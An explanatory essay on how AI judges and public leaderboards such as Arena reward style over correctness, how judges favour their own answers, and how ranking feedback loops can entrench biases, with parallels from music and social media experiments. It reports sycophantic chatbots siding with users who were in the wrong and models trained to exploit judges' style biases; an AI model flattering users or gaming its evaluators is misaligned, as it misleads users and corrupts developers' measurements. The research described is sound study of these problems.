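In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) studied Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular test in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with those of a fixed baseline model. They took one high-scoring model's answers, made one kind of change to all of them, and had the judge score them again. When the change was to style, they told the model doing the rewriting to keep every factual claim.

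| Change to every answer | Fall in the judge's score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made false | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

A model that won half its comparisons would still have won about 43% of them if every answer contained an error, but only 2% if its tone were sarcastic. Most people would dislike the sarcasm too. The compressed answers are more telling because a reader might have preferred them, yet the judge penalised them almost five times as heavily as the false ones.

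Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness separately before giving an overall verdict. Across the models they tested, the style rating had a correlation of 0.999 with the verdict, compared with 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. A judge that favors an answer may rate it highly on every criterion, so these correlations don't prove that style decided the verdicts. The pattern was nearly identical for four judges from OpenAI and Anthropic, so averaging their verdicts would not have removed it.

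The judge's ranking of eight leading models had a correlation of 0.81 with the public's ranking on Chatbot Arena. Its correlations with the rankings from two collections of tests with known answers were lower, at 0.40 and 0.51. The public's ranking matched those tests better, at 0.68 and 0.65. Eight models are too few for precise figures, but the judge seems to have reproduced much of the voters' preferences while reflecting correctness less well than they did.

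### What newer judges reward

Judges have since become less alike. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested five models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that their largest bias was about style, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose. Llama and two Gemini models preferred longer answers, GPT-4o was roughly neutral on length, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards concise answers. Given an answer and a copy with its ending cut off, all five picked the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

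An AI judge can be neutral on average and still easy to sway. According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites*, researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University found that GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its choices when they rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, and 36.6% when they changed the length. Reversals in opposite directions would cancel out in an average like Soumik's.

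*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared the votes of 102 researchers with the verdicts of four open models acting as judges, using the same 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions. The researchers had no clear preference for length, but two of the judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, were strongly biased toward longer answers. Adding an instruction to counter this bias left at least 97% of each judge's verdicts unchanged.

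Skywork, the only one of the four judges trained as a reward model, barely responded to length but penalized extra citations more heavily than people did. When an answer had one standard deviation more citations than its rival, its chance of winning fell by 3.5 percentage points with people and by 12.8 with Skywork. All four judges also favored a variety of sources about three or four times as strongly as people did, although only the people could open the sources.

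These are models from 2024 and 2025. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, tested three much newer judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro. On the DSArena website, users upload a dataset with a question and choose between two complete reports by unnamed models. The judges reviewed 500 of these pairs and agreed with the user about two-thirds of the time. They differed from users mainly in which features they favoured:

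| Report with more of this feature | Users chose it | Judges chose it, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Figures | 69.7% | 56.7% |
| Pages | 68.9% | 57.6% |
| Tool calls (steps such as running code) | 60.6% | 67.9% |
| Generated files | 64.9% | 71.7% |

In 37 pairs, the three AI judges agreed that one report had better charts and the other was more correct. The judges chose the more correct report in 29, 25 and 29 of these pairs, while users chose it in only 15. In one pair about survival times, the user preferred the report with stronger charts, while all three judges preferred the other. The reasons given by two of the judges were that this report properly accounted for subjects whose outcome was still unknown and did not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two groups were the same.

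This is the best evidence that current judges are less swayed by appearance than people are, but the judges themselves decided which report was more correct, so the result partly shows only that they were consistent with their own assessments. Feuer and colleagues' judge wasn't reliably consistent even in that way, since it often noticed the style and let the error pass.

The judges' preference for tool calls and extra files could become a new style bias. More checking often improves an analysis, but a model trained on such verdicts might learn to run unnecessary checks and list trivial caveats. Sun and colleagues warn that a scoring scheme can undervalue insight and clear communication if it heavily rewards stated limitations. Google evidently still considers the older biases unsolved. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports company guidance that AI judges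 can favour long answers, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and miss wrong or unsafe answers.

### When the judge wrote one of the answers

Human voters rarely have a stake in which answer wins, but an AI judge may be comparing another model's answer with its own. Choosing its own answer is called self-preference, which is legitimate if that answer is better and harmful if it is worse.

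An AI judge can favour its own answers because it makes the same mistakes when judging as when answering. A model that treats every fourth year as a leap year will answer that 1900 was one, and as a judge it will mark the correct answer wrong. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* also found that self-preference rises with a model's ability to recognise its own writing, so familiarity may matter as well as shared mistakes.

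Cover letters and summaries have no answer key, which makes legitimate and harmful self-preference hard to separate. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, therefore used mathematics problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. Keeping only the cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Chen and colleagues calculated two measures:

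$$\text{legitimate share} = \frac{\text{times the judge picks its own correct answer}}{\text{times the judge picks its own answer}}$$

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{times the judge picks its own wrong answer}}{\text{times its own answer is wrong and the other is correct}}$$

On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest model, had a legitimate share of about 97%. But when it was wrong and its rival was right, it still picked its own answer 86% of the time. This harmful rate was 73% on the factual questions. Both measures were generally higher for stronger models.

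The two results are compatible because a strong model's answer is seldom the wrong one. Suppose that on 100 problems exactly one of two answers is correct, and the judge is right on 95 and the other model on 5. If the judge picks its own answer on all 95 and on 4 of the other 5, its legitimate share is 96% and its harmful rate is 80%. It judges 96 of the 100 problems correctly but catches only one of its own five mistakes. Having the judge reason at length before its verdict reduced the harmful rate.

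When an AI judge seems to favour its own answers, the cause may sometimes be inability rather than bias. A judge that can't solve a problem is likely to misjudge answers to it, whoever wrote them. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adjusted for this across 37,448 queries, and only 51% of the original findings of self-preference remained statistically significant. Developers who rely on the verdicts get a wrong result in either case, but a judge that merely lacks knowledge would make the same mistake about another model's answer.

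### Self-preference without an answer key

Yang and colleagues tested whether models favour their own answers over others of equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored answers by 20 other models to 100 everyday questions, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by no more than 0.25 points out of 10. In one pair, both answers recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar. They counted how often each of these models picked its own answer from such pairs, then subtracted a baseline calculated from pairs that didn't include its answers.

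More capable models were no fairer as judges, and some that easily recognised large differences in quality still clearly favoured their own answers. The paired answers were only roughly equal in quality, since the two scoring models gave the same answer scores that differed by 0.54 points on average. But three human experts, reviewing cases chosen to be difficult, agreed with the method's division into equal and unequal pairs 79.8% of the time. Having judges compare answers on one criterion at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

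In September 2026, Arena compared AI judges with human voters and found that the judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. At that rate, if people chose a model's answer in 40 of 100 battles, the same model acting as judge would choose it in 68. A gap this large could easily reorder a leaderboard. Some of the gap may be harmless, because a judge that correctly prefers its own accurate answer to an appealing but wrong one will also differ from the voters. Arena has a commercial interest in showing that AI judges are a poor substitute for human voters.

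Comparing an AI judge's rankings with those of other AI judges can show whether it favours its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered medical questions and ranked all eight answers. Every model, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest, placed its own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 positions. The eight models can't all have been right, because moving one answer up the ranking moves another down.

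*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant tendency for judges to favour answers from their own model family in any of the three families tested, after controlling for quality differences that people had noticed and tastes that other judges shared. The study used older models and had judges score single answers instead of choosing between two, so it doesn't contradict the medical result, but it suggests that self-preference depends on the judge and the task.

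A developer can avoid most self-preference by choosing a judge unrelated to the models under test, but this doesn't remove biases that many judges share, such as the preference for style in Feuer and colleagues' experiment. Besides ranking models on leaderboards, AI judges label data for training new ones, and *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) notes that the judges' biases may carry over to those models.

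### What AI judges can check

The argument for AI judges is that they can do work voters will not do. The reports on DSArena average about 3,200 words, so reading two carefully would take nearly half an hour. Many users presumably look at the charts and main findings instead. An AI judge can read everything, rerun a calculation or look up a claim, as Arena's fact-checking software does. Developers can also measure a judge's errors on questions with known answers before relying on it, which is harder with a changing crowd of anonymous visitors.

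Such checks work best when the judge is competent. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models that solved more problems were also better at recognising correct solutions, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. On problems beyond its ability, a judge without tools is much like the voter who half remembers the leap-year rule. But voters' individual mistakes partly cancel out across thousands of votes, whereas a single judge makes the same mistake each time the same kind of answer comes up, and a model in training can learn to exploit it.

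## How a bias in ranking feeds itself

A bias in a ranking feeds itself only if the ranking changes something the next ranking depends on. This could happen in four ways. Suppose the friendly chatbot from the leap-year example has reached first place on a leaderboard, partly because of its headings and compliments.

1. Exposure: journalists and customers notice the chatbot in first place, so more people try it. Some of them rate it highly or recommend it partly because it is already popular, which keeps it on top.
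2. Data: people post the answers they like, and developers save the ones that win. Those answers become training examples for the next model, which pays more compliments. People then pick their favourites from its answers.
3. Competition: rival developers see what wins and train their own models to write that way. A developer who still wants to stand out has to go further.
4. Audience: users who enjoy compliments come back, and users who find them tiresome leave. Others get used to compliments and miss them elsewhere. Either way, the next votes come from people who like compliments more than the previous voters did.

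A feedback loop closes when its last step adds to the bias that started it. Evidence for a single step is easy to find, but it doesn't show that the loop closes. For example, a company may advertise its high rank without the advertisement changing any votes.

### A simple model of a loop

The model below is an illustration, not a description of any real leaderboard. Let *B* be the bias in one round, such as the number of undeserved points that a habit earns. In the next round, the voters' own leaning adds a constant push, *b*, and the loop carries over the existing bias multiplied by a number *g*, the gain:

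$$B_{\text{next}} = b + g\,B$$

If the bias settles, it is the same from one round to the next, so *B* = *b* + *gB*. Solving for *B* gives the level at which it settles:

$$B = \frac{b}{1-g}$$

This works only if *g* is below 1. The earlier example, in which an advantage of 10 points levelled off at 20, had a push of 10 and a gain of 0.5. With a push of 1 and no bias at the start, the bias develops like this:

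| Gain | After 1 round | After 4 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 30 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.4 | 6.5 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 30 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 1 | 4.6 | 15.9 | 164.5 | No limit |

The outcome is hard to predict from the first few rounds. After four rounds, a bias that will settle at 10 has reached 3.4, and one that will never settle has reached 4.6. When the gain is close to 1, small changes in it have a large effect. Lowering the gain from 0.9 to 0.8 halves the final bias from 10 to 5, the same effect as halving the voters' original leaning.

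The gain also determines how long a one-off disturbance lasts. If someone adds a batch of fake votes and then stops, the share of the effect left after *t* rounds is *g*ᵗ. After four rounds, about 6% is left at a gain of 0.5 and about 66% at a gain of 0.9. Researchers can therefore learn about a loop by planting a false signal and watching whether it fades.

The gain can also be negative. If people tire of a habit once they see it everywhere, more of it in one round reduces demand for it in the next. At a gain of −0.5, the bias settles at 0.67, below the original push. No real bias can grow forever, since a chatbot, for example, can't compliment people in more than 100% of its answers. In practice, a gain above 1 means that the bias grows until something outside the model stops it.

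### When a prediction changes the outcome

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when similar loops settle in a much wider class of systems. In their opening example, a bank predicts that a loan applicant may default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model, the new data include defaults that its own predictions helped to cause.

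Perdomo and colleagues treat the data as depending on the model's settings. They call the data *ε*-sensitive if moving the settings by one unit shifts the data by at most *ε*. Two more numbers describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. The first, *γ*, is the least sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings change. The second, *β*, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the settings change. (This *β* has nothing to do with optimisation pressure.) Retraining is certain to settle if

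$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma} < 1$$

The left-hand side acts like the gain. Retraining any two models, each on the data it brings about, multiplies the difference between them by at most *εβ*/*γ*. If that number is below 1, the difference shrinks with every round, and every starting point leads to the same final model. At 1 or above, retraining can fail to settle. In one example, where *γ* is zero, the model jumps between 1 and −1 forever.

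Another of their examples has exactly the form *b* + *gB*. A system predicts the toss of a biased coin, and the prediction influences the coin. Suppose the coin would come up heads 60% of the time without any prediction, a tilt of 10 points from even, and each point of tilt the system predicts adds 0.3 points to the coin's tilt. The first model, trained on data from before any predictions, predicts 60%. Heads then come up 63% of the time, so the next model predicts 63%. Heads then come up 63.9% of the time, and as the cycle repeats, the rate settles at about 64.3%.

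At that point the system's prediction of 64.3% heads matches the results, so a check against fresh data would find no error, even though the system itself caused 4.3 points of the tilt toward heads. Similarly, a leaderboard that agrees with new votes might be unbiased, or it might have settled into a loop in which it helps shape those votes.

Retraining can also settle on a poor model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which it settles on the model with the highest possible error, measured on the outcomes that the model itself brings about. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, showed that retraining settles in more cases, and can settle faster, if developers use data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. The resulting model may still be a poor one.

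### Songs, comments and planted popularity

The best evidence that exposure loops can occur comes from a music experiment known as Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts reported in *Science* in 2006. On a website, 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

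Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, yet the hits varied across the eight worlds, so popularity did not depend only on the songs. The popular songs also took a larger share of downloads than they did among visitors who saw no counts. When the researchers listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them over a grid, success became more unequal and harder to predict.

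Quality still limited how well or badly a song could do. The songs that the independent visitors liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but a song in between could end up almost anywhere in the rankings. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th among the independent visitors but first in one world and 40th in another.

In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, published in 2008, Salganik and Watts let real download counts build up, then reversed the ranking, so that the most downloaded song appeared to be the least downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the reversed order did not hold for the market as a whole. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, perhaps because the list now led them to songs they didn't like.

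In terms of the simple model, the loop preserved much of the disturbance, but the appeal of the best songs eventually outweighed it. The download counts were also a mixed signal. A visitor facing 48 unknown songs saves time by starting with the popular ones, which is a sensible way to find good music if the counts are genuine. Inverting the counts did harm because people had good reason to rely on them.

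Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested a much smaller signal. Over five months, they gave a single upvote or downvote to randomly chosen comments on a social news site, out of more than 100,000, and left the rest alone for comparison. The planted upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average. A planted downvote also attracted more downvotes, but other users offset them with upvotes, and final ratings ended up about the same as they would have been. A feedback loop can evidently amplify undeserved praise more than undeserved blame.

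These experiments used real people and random assignment, and they measured the whole loop, from popularity to choices and back to popularity. On a leaderboard for AI models, two design features hinder this loop.

### Why blind votes break the loop, and where it can resume

Voting on Arena is blind, so voters can't favour the first-placed model because of its rank. A regular visitor might be able to guess which model wrote an answer from the model's habits.

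The scoring method also gives no credit for the number of votes. A song with a thousand extra downloads moves up the list, but a model with a thousand extra battles gains points only if it wins more of them than its score predicts. On LMArena's *Image Edit Arena* (2026), a leaderboard for models that alter pictures, the sixth-placed model had taken part in 9,654,346 votes in January and the first-placed model in 28,444. If votes had counted like downloads, the sixth model would have led the first by a factor of more than 300. The extra votes only made its score more precise. Its margin of error was 2 points, compared with 8 for the leader.

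The protection ends once the rankings are public. In August 2026, Microsoft AI announced its new image generator under the headline *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026). The announcement said the generator scored 79 Arena points higher than the previous version overall and 91 points higher for pictures containing text. If a designer reads this and chooses the generator, her ratings and repeat visits may help the company train its next version.

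Such a company would benefit from its rank even though no Arena voter knew the rank. The advantage could be legitimate, because data from more users can make a model better. It would perpetuate a bias only if the rank was partly undeserved and the new users rewarded the same habit in their ratings. Experiments with songs and comments have shown the full exposure loop, but for AI leaderboards it remains an inference from steps that each seem likely.

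### Retraining on the outputs people pick

The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the user can choose one to enlarge. The public dataset JourneyDB contains only images chosen this way, so training an image generator on it passes on those users' tastes. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when developers repeat this selection and training many times.

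In their model, a generator produces *K* outputs, and a person picks one. The chance of picking an output grows with its reward *r*, following the Bradley-Terry formula extended to more than two options:

$$P(\text{pick } x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

The next generator learns to imitate only the picked outputs. If people choose from a very large number of outputs each time, one round changes the probability of output *x* as follows:

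$$p_{\text{next}}(x) = p(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\text{average of } e^{r}}$$

This is the RLHF formula that Shapira and colleagues used, at an optimisation pressure of 1. Each further round multiplies by the same factor, so *t* rounds of picking and retraining have the same effect as RLHF at a pressure of *t*. The developer doesn't need a reward model or a record of the rejected outputs. A developer who collects popular images or answers from the web could therefore be optimising for popularity without meaning to.

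The table applies Ferbach and colleagues' formulas to the earlier illustration of sycophancy, in which raters chose an agreeing answer over a correcting one 62% of the time and 30% of the original answers agreed with the user's false belief. In the last column, half of the training examples in every round are original answers that raters haven't filtered.

| Rounds of retraining | Agreeing answers, picked from very many | Agreeing answers, picked from pairs | Picked from pairs, half original data |
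|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 41% | 35% | 33% |
| 2 | 54% | 41% | 34% |
| 4 | 76% | 52% | 35% |
| 8 | 96% | 75% | 35% |

Choosing from pairs slows the loop, but given enough rounds, all of the answers would still agree with the false belief. Adding original data stops the loop, because it pulls the share of answers that agree back towards 30% each round. But if only a tenth of the examples were original, that share would settle at about 73%.

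Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit of this kind. If people pick from *K* outputs, the generator stays within a fixed distance of the original data as long as picked outputs make up less than 1/*K* of its training data. With Midjourney's four images, the limit would be a quarter. The average reward still rises, so the generator keeps some of the benefit of people's choices. Above the 1/*K* limit the proof no longer applies, though the loop may well settle anyway.

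They tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as aeroplanes and cats, using an image classifier in place of people. They kept one generated picture in 20 each round and retrained the generator ten times. When the reward favoured aeroplanes, the generator ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. They then rewarded any picture that the classifier recognised with confidence, whatever its class. The proportions of the classes still drifted further and further apart, because some classes were easier for the classifier to recognise than others. When filtered pictures made up only a third of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly even and the average reward rose before levelling off.

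As with RLHF, a mild preference for corrections would gradually eliminate the false belief instead. In either case, variety disappears because the generator concentrates on whatever scores highest. Someone can also deliberately steer a generator by choosing the pictures. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not prevent such steering.

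These experiments used small generators, with a classifier choosing among their outputs, and the theory assumes that people's tastes never change and that each generator learns its examples perfectly. OpenAI's goblins are a looser example from a deployed system. The habit did pass from one model's outputs into the next model's training data, but through the company's own reward rather than the public's choices.

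### Training on Arena's votes

Arena has trained systems on its visitors' votes and then entered them in its own battles. In February 2026 it released Max, a router, or program that passes each prompt to the existing model it predicts will do best. According to Arena's *Introducing Max*, the company built it on more than 5 million votes. A version entered in blind battles under the codename "theta-hat" came first on the overall leaderboard with 1,500 points. A faster version scored 1,495 and began replying more than 16 seconds sooner than the next-best model.

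Arena made the faster variant of Max the default in Direct Chat, where a visitor talks to one model at a time. Past votes therefore influence which models these visitors encounter. Arena's *How to use Max Smart-Router in Arena* (2026) says that Max handled only text at launch, but a later version added images, web search and programming. Arena's *Multimodal Max* reports that, for questions about images, Max sent 62% of battle prompts to a single OpenAI model. Sending the other 38% elsewhere raised its score by 12 points. Its choices for text were more evenly spread.

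The exposure may feed back into the ranking through the one-model chats that Arena turns into battles. Voters in those battles favoured the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. If Max had chosen that model because of its past votes, those votes would be helping the company win new ones. It is unclear whether the battles included chats that Max had handled. Even if they did, the term that Arena added to its calculation should remove most of the advantage, so this is one of the few possible loops with a specific correction.

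A router can only choose among existing models, but Arena also changed models by training image generators on 5 million votes combined with scores on written criteria. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that in blind battles on the live leaderboard, FLUX.2-dev rose from 1,132.8 points to 1,190.3 after the first stage of training and 1,202.1 after the third. Arena kept all other settings the same, so the training accounts for the gain. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the final version should beat the original in 60 votes out of 100. Another generator, Ideogram 4, reached 1,223.5 points, 19.5 more than the previous best open model.

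Arena announced that FLUX.2-dev was second on the leaderboard. It probably meant second among open models, whose files anyone can download, since a score of 1,204 ranked ninth overall on Arena's image leaderboard of June 2026.

In both projects, people voted, Arena trained a system on the votes, and the system won more votes. This single round of the loop doesn't establish that a bias grew. A higher score could come from better pictures, and Arena found that Max did about as well as the leading models on standard benchmarks, although it had not been optimised for them. A reward model trained on people's choices could also pass on a preference for attractive faces, like those Mannering and colleagues tested. To find out, researchers would have to measure this bias before and after training, then train another generator on votes about the new pictures and measure it again.

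### Why copying can hide a bias

Arena's scores measure only how models compare with one another. If a habit earns a model 14 extra points in the competition loop and every rival then copies it, the advantage disappears. The leaderboard looks as it did before, but all the models' answers have changed, perhaps for the worse.

No developer can safely drop the habit at that stage, because the first to do so would lose the 14 points. Style control can't easily reveal the change either, because it relies on differences between answers. If all models wrote equally long answers, it would have no differences in length to learn from, even if every answer were twice as long as it should be.

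The copying can escalate if voters always prefer the longer of two answers, because each developer then has a reason to make its answers slightly longer than the others', until cost or readers' patience sets a limit. If voters instead like 400-word answers best, developers should stop at about 400 words. Something similar to the escalation in length could happen with compliments, though people probably become suspicious of those sooner.

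There is good evidence that labs have an incentive to rank well. Microsoft AI measures its progress in Arena points, and some labs test several versions of a model on the leaderboard before releasing one. In El and Zou's simulation, training models on the messages that won an audience's approval often made their later messages less honest. But the experiment covered only one round with simulated audiences, and neither model was copying a rival. No study seems to have followed a habit from a winning model to its competitors and into the next ranking.

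Developers can also compete by making better products. In November 2026 Arena reported training a model with a reward based only on an AI agent's interactions with the applications the model built. The agent clicked through them as a user would, and the model gained 50 Arena points. If training on tests of whether an application works can add nearly as many points as training on votes did for FLUX.2-dev, a company that wants a higher rank doesn't have to copy its rivals' style.

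### Users who return to a flattering chatbot

Compliments could also change who votes. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people. In cases from a Reddit forum where the community had decided that the user was in the wrong, the models took the user's side 51% of the time.

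The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Half of the chatbots took the participant's side. In the other two, participants imagined themselves in somebody else's conflict and read a single reply.

People whose actions the chatbot had endorsed became more certain they were in the right, by 25% in the live conversations and by 43% and 62% in the imagined ones. They were also 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in the imagined conflicts, 50% of participants who had read an endorsing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

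They nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more, and rated their likelihood of returning to it with similar questions as about 13% higher. Many called it objective or fair. In the 2025 preprint of the study, participants mentioned objectivity about equally often whichever chatbot they had used, so they seem not to have recognised the flattery. A reply's verdict on what people had done mattered more than its tone, which made no significant difference to how far the reply changed their judgement of the conflict.

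The preference may be weaker in ordinary use than it appears in the experiment, for two reasons. First, the researchers instructed the less agreeable chatbot in the live conversations to treat the participant's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, which few people would enjoy for eight rounds. A tactful chatbot that raised the other person's point of view might have done better. Second, participants only said that they would return, and the researchers did not track whether they did.

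If users who like flattery are more likely to stay than those who dislike it, the mix of people rating a model could change even though nobody's taste has. In an invented example, 1,000 users are split evenly between the two groups, and each month 90% of those who like flattery and 80% of those who dislike it stay. After six months, about 266 of the first group and 131 of the second remain, so 67% of the users now like flattery. A developer who trained on their ratings would find stronger support for flattery than before, and a more flattering model might drive away more of the users who dislike it. A company that measured satisfaction only among its current users would see the figure improve.

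People's tastes and beliefs might also change. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Glickman and Sharot as evidence that repeated exchanges with AI can entrench people's biases. Cheng and colleagues' own experiments measured a single session, so they can't show whether someone who uses a flattering chatbot for a year comes to expect flattery. The researchers therefore describe a feedback loop between users' preferences and training as a risk. Experiments support the first steps of this loop, but its effect on later votes and models is an inference.

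### Several weak loops at once

The four loops can act on the same bias, and if their effects add up, so do their gains. With a push of 1, a single loop with a gain of 0.2 would settle at only 1.25, but four such loops have a combined gain of 0.8 and would settle at 5. If each had a gain of 0.3, any one alone would settle at 1.43, but together their gain would be 1.2 and the bias would not settle. Evidence that each loop is weak therefore doesn't show that their combined effect is weak. A backlash among users would reduce the total gain and could hold it below 1.

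Nobody seems to have estimated the gain for an AI leaderboard. Three measurements would be enough in principle. If a habit made answers 40 words too long in one release, 60 in the next and 70 in the one after, the second increase would be half the first, so the gain would be 0.5 and the excess would settle at 80 words. Estimating the gain is harder in practice because developers change many things between releases, and answers may also grow longer because people ask harder questions.

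An experiment like the one with planted upvotes would separate these causes. A developer could train two copies of a model, adding a known amount of needless length to the training examples for one of them. Separate groups of users would then vote on each copy's answers, and the developer would retrain each copy on its own group's votes. The share of the added length that remained after each round would estimate the gain. With only two groups of users, the experiment would capture the data loop and perhaps some of the audience loop. It would miss competition, which requires rivals who are free to copy.

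## What social media ranking shows

Billions of people read feeds ranked by engagement, and researchers have studied the results for years. They have compared ranked feeds with unranked ones, switched the ranking off for weeks at a time and rearranged posts as people read them. Reporters have also obtained internal documents about what happened when Facebook changed its formula. This evidence covers how authors behave once they know what a ranking rewards, which nobody has measured well for AI.

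Arguments about social media feeds often mix up three questions: which posts a ranking amplifies, how authors adapt to it, and whether people end up with less accurate information. For example, a ranking might promote angry posts that are true, or authors might become shriller without anyone believing more falsehoods. There is good evidence on amplification, fair evidence on adaptation, and little on accuracy.

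### What the ranking amplifies

Angry posts attract replies and shares, but this doesn't establish that ranking algorithms spread them, because someone who follows angry people will see angry posts in any order. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) accounted for this by comparing two feeds for the same person at the same moment.

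In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X). A browser extension saved the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-ranked feed, and they also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the differences in ratings between the ranked and chronological feeds, measured in standard deviations. If anger ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would make a typical tweet in the ranked feed angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed.

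| What participants rated | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | Not asked | +0.24 |
| Wish to see tweets like this one | +0.06 | −0.18 |

People also felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading the political tweets the ranking chose. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than readers, rated the tweets' content, so oversensitive readers can't be the whole explanation.

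Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly better than the chronological ones, but they wanted fewer of the political ones. Yet in Twitter's internal tests, people had spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. For political tweets, at least, the ranking favored what people reacted to over what they said they wanted.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each participant most wanted to see, out of roughly 20. It was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's feed. But most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's feed, and fewer tweets came from people on that side. The new feed may have lacked civil posts by opponents that participants would have welcomed, because it drew on only about 20 tweets.

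Anger is only part of what a ranking can change. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, collected the first 100 posts that several hundred X users would see in each type of feed in the summer of 2023. Posts in the ranked feed had an average of 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, though some of those likes were presumably a result of the ranking. The mix of authors was different too:

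| Type of account | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |

Hostility may not be the reason political posts rank highly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found that political posts on X got more engagement than other posts, but that the most hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. This seems to conflict with the Twitter audit, possibly because X's ranking had already selected the posts in their data. If a ranking adds hostile posts until the last ones added are no more engaging than the rest, the posts people see could get similar engagement even if the ranking has promoted hostility.

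### How authors adapt

According to the British Psychological Society's *“Liking” outraged posts encourages people to express more outrage in the future*, a 2021 study by William Brady and colleagues found that likes and shares teach people to express more outrage. People also learned to express outrage from the networks around them. Likes and shares had more influence on people in politically moderate networks than on those in extreme networks, where outrage was already common. Because the likes come from other users, this learning could also happen in a chronological feed, but a ranking that shows angry posts to more people gives their authors more likes to learn from.

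Facebook's experience is the best-documented case of authors adapting to a new formula. In January 2018 the company announced it would reorganise its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions". It cited research suggesting that chatting with friends was better for people than passively watching videos, and it was also worried that comments and original posts were declining. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) used internal documents to reconstruct what followed. Under the company's point system, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a substantial comment 30. Facebook added multipliers that depended on how the people involved knew each other.

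That autumn, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed complained to Facebook about the success of a BuzzFeed post listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. If every comment had counted as substantial, the comments alone would have earned 480,000 points before multipliers, the same as 480,000 likes. News videos and articles about self-care and animals had trouble reaching an audience. He wrote that BuzzFeed's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

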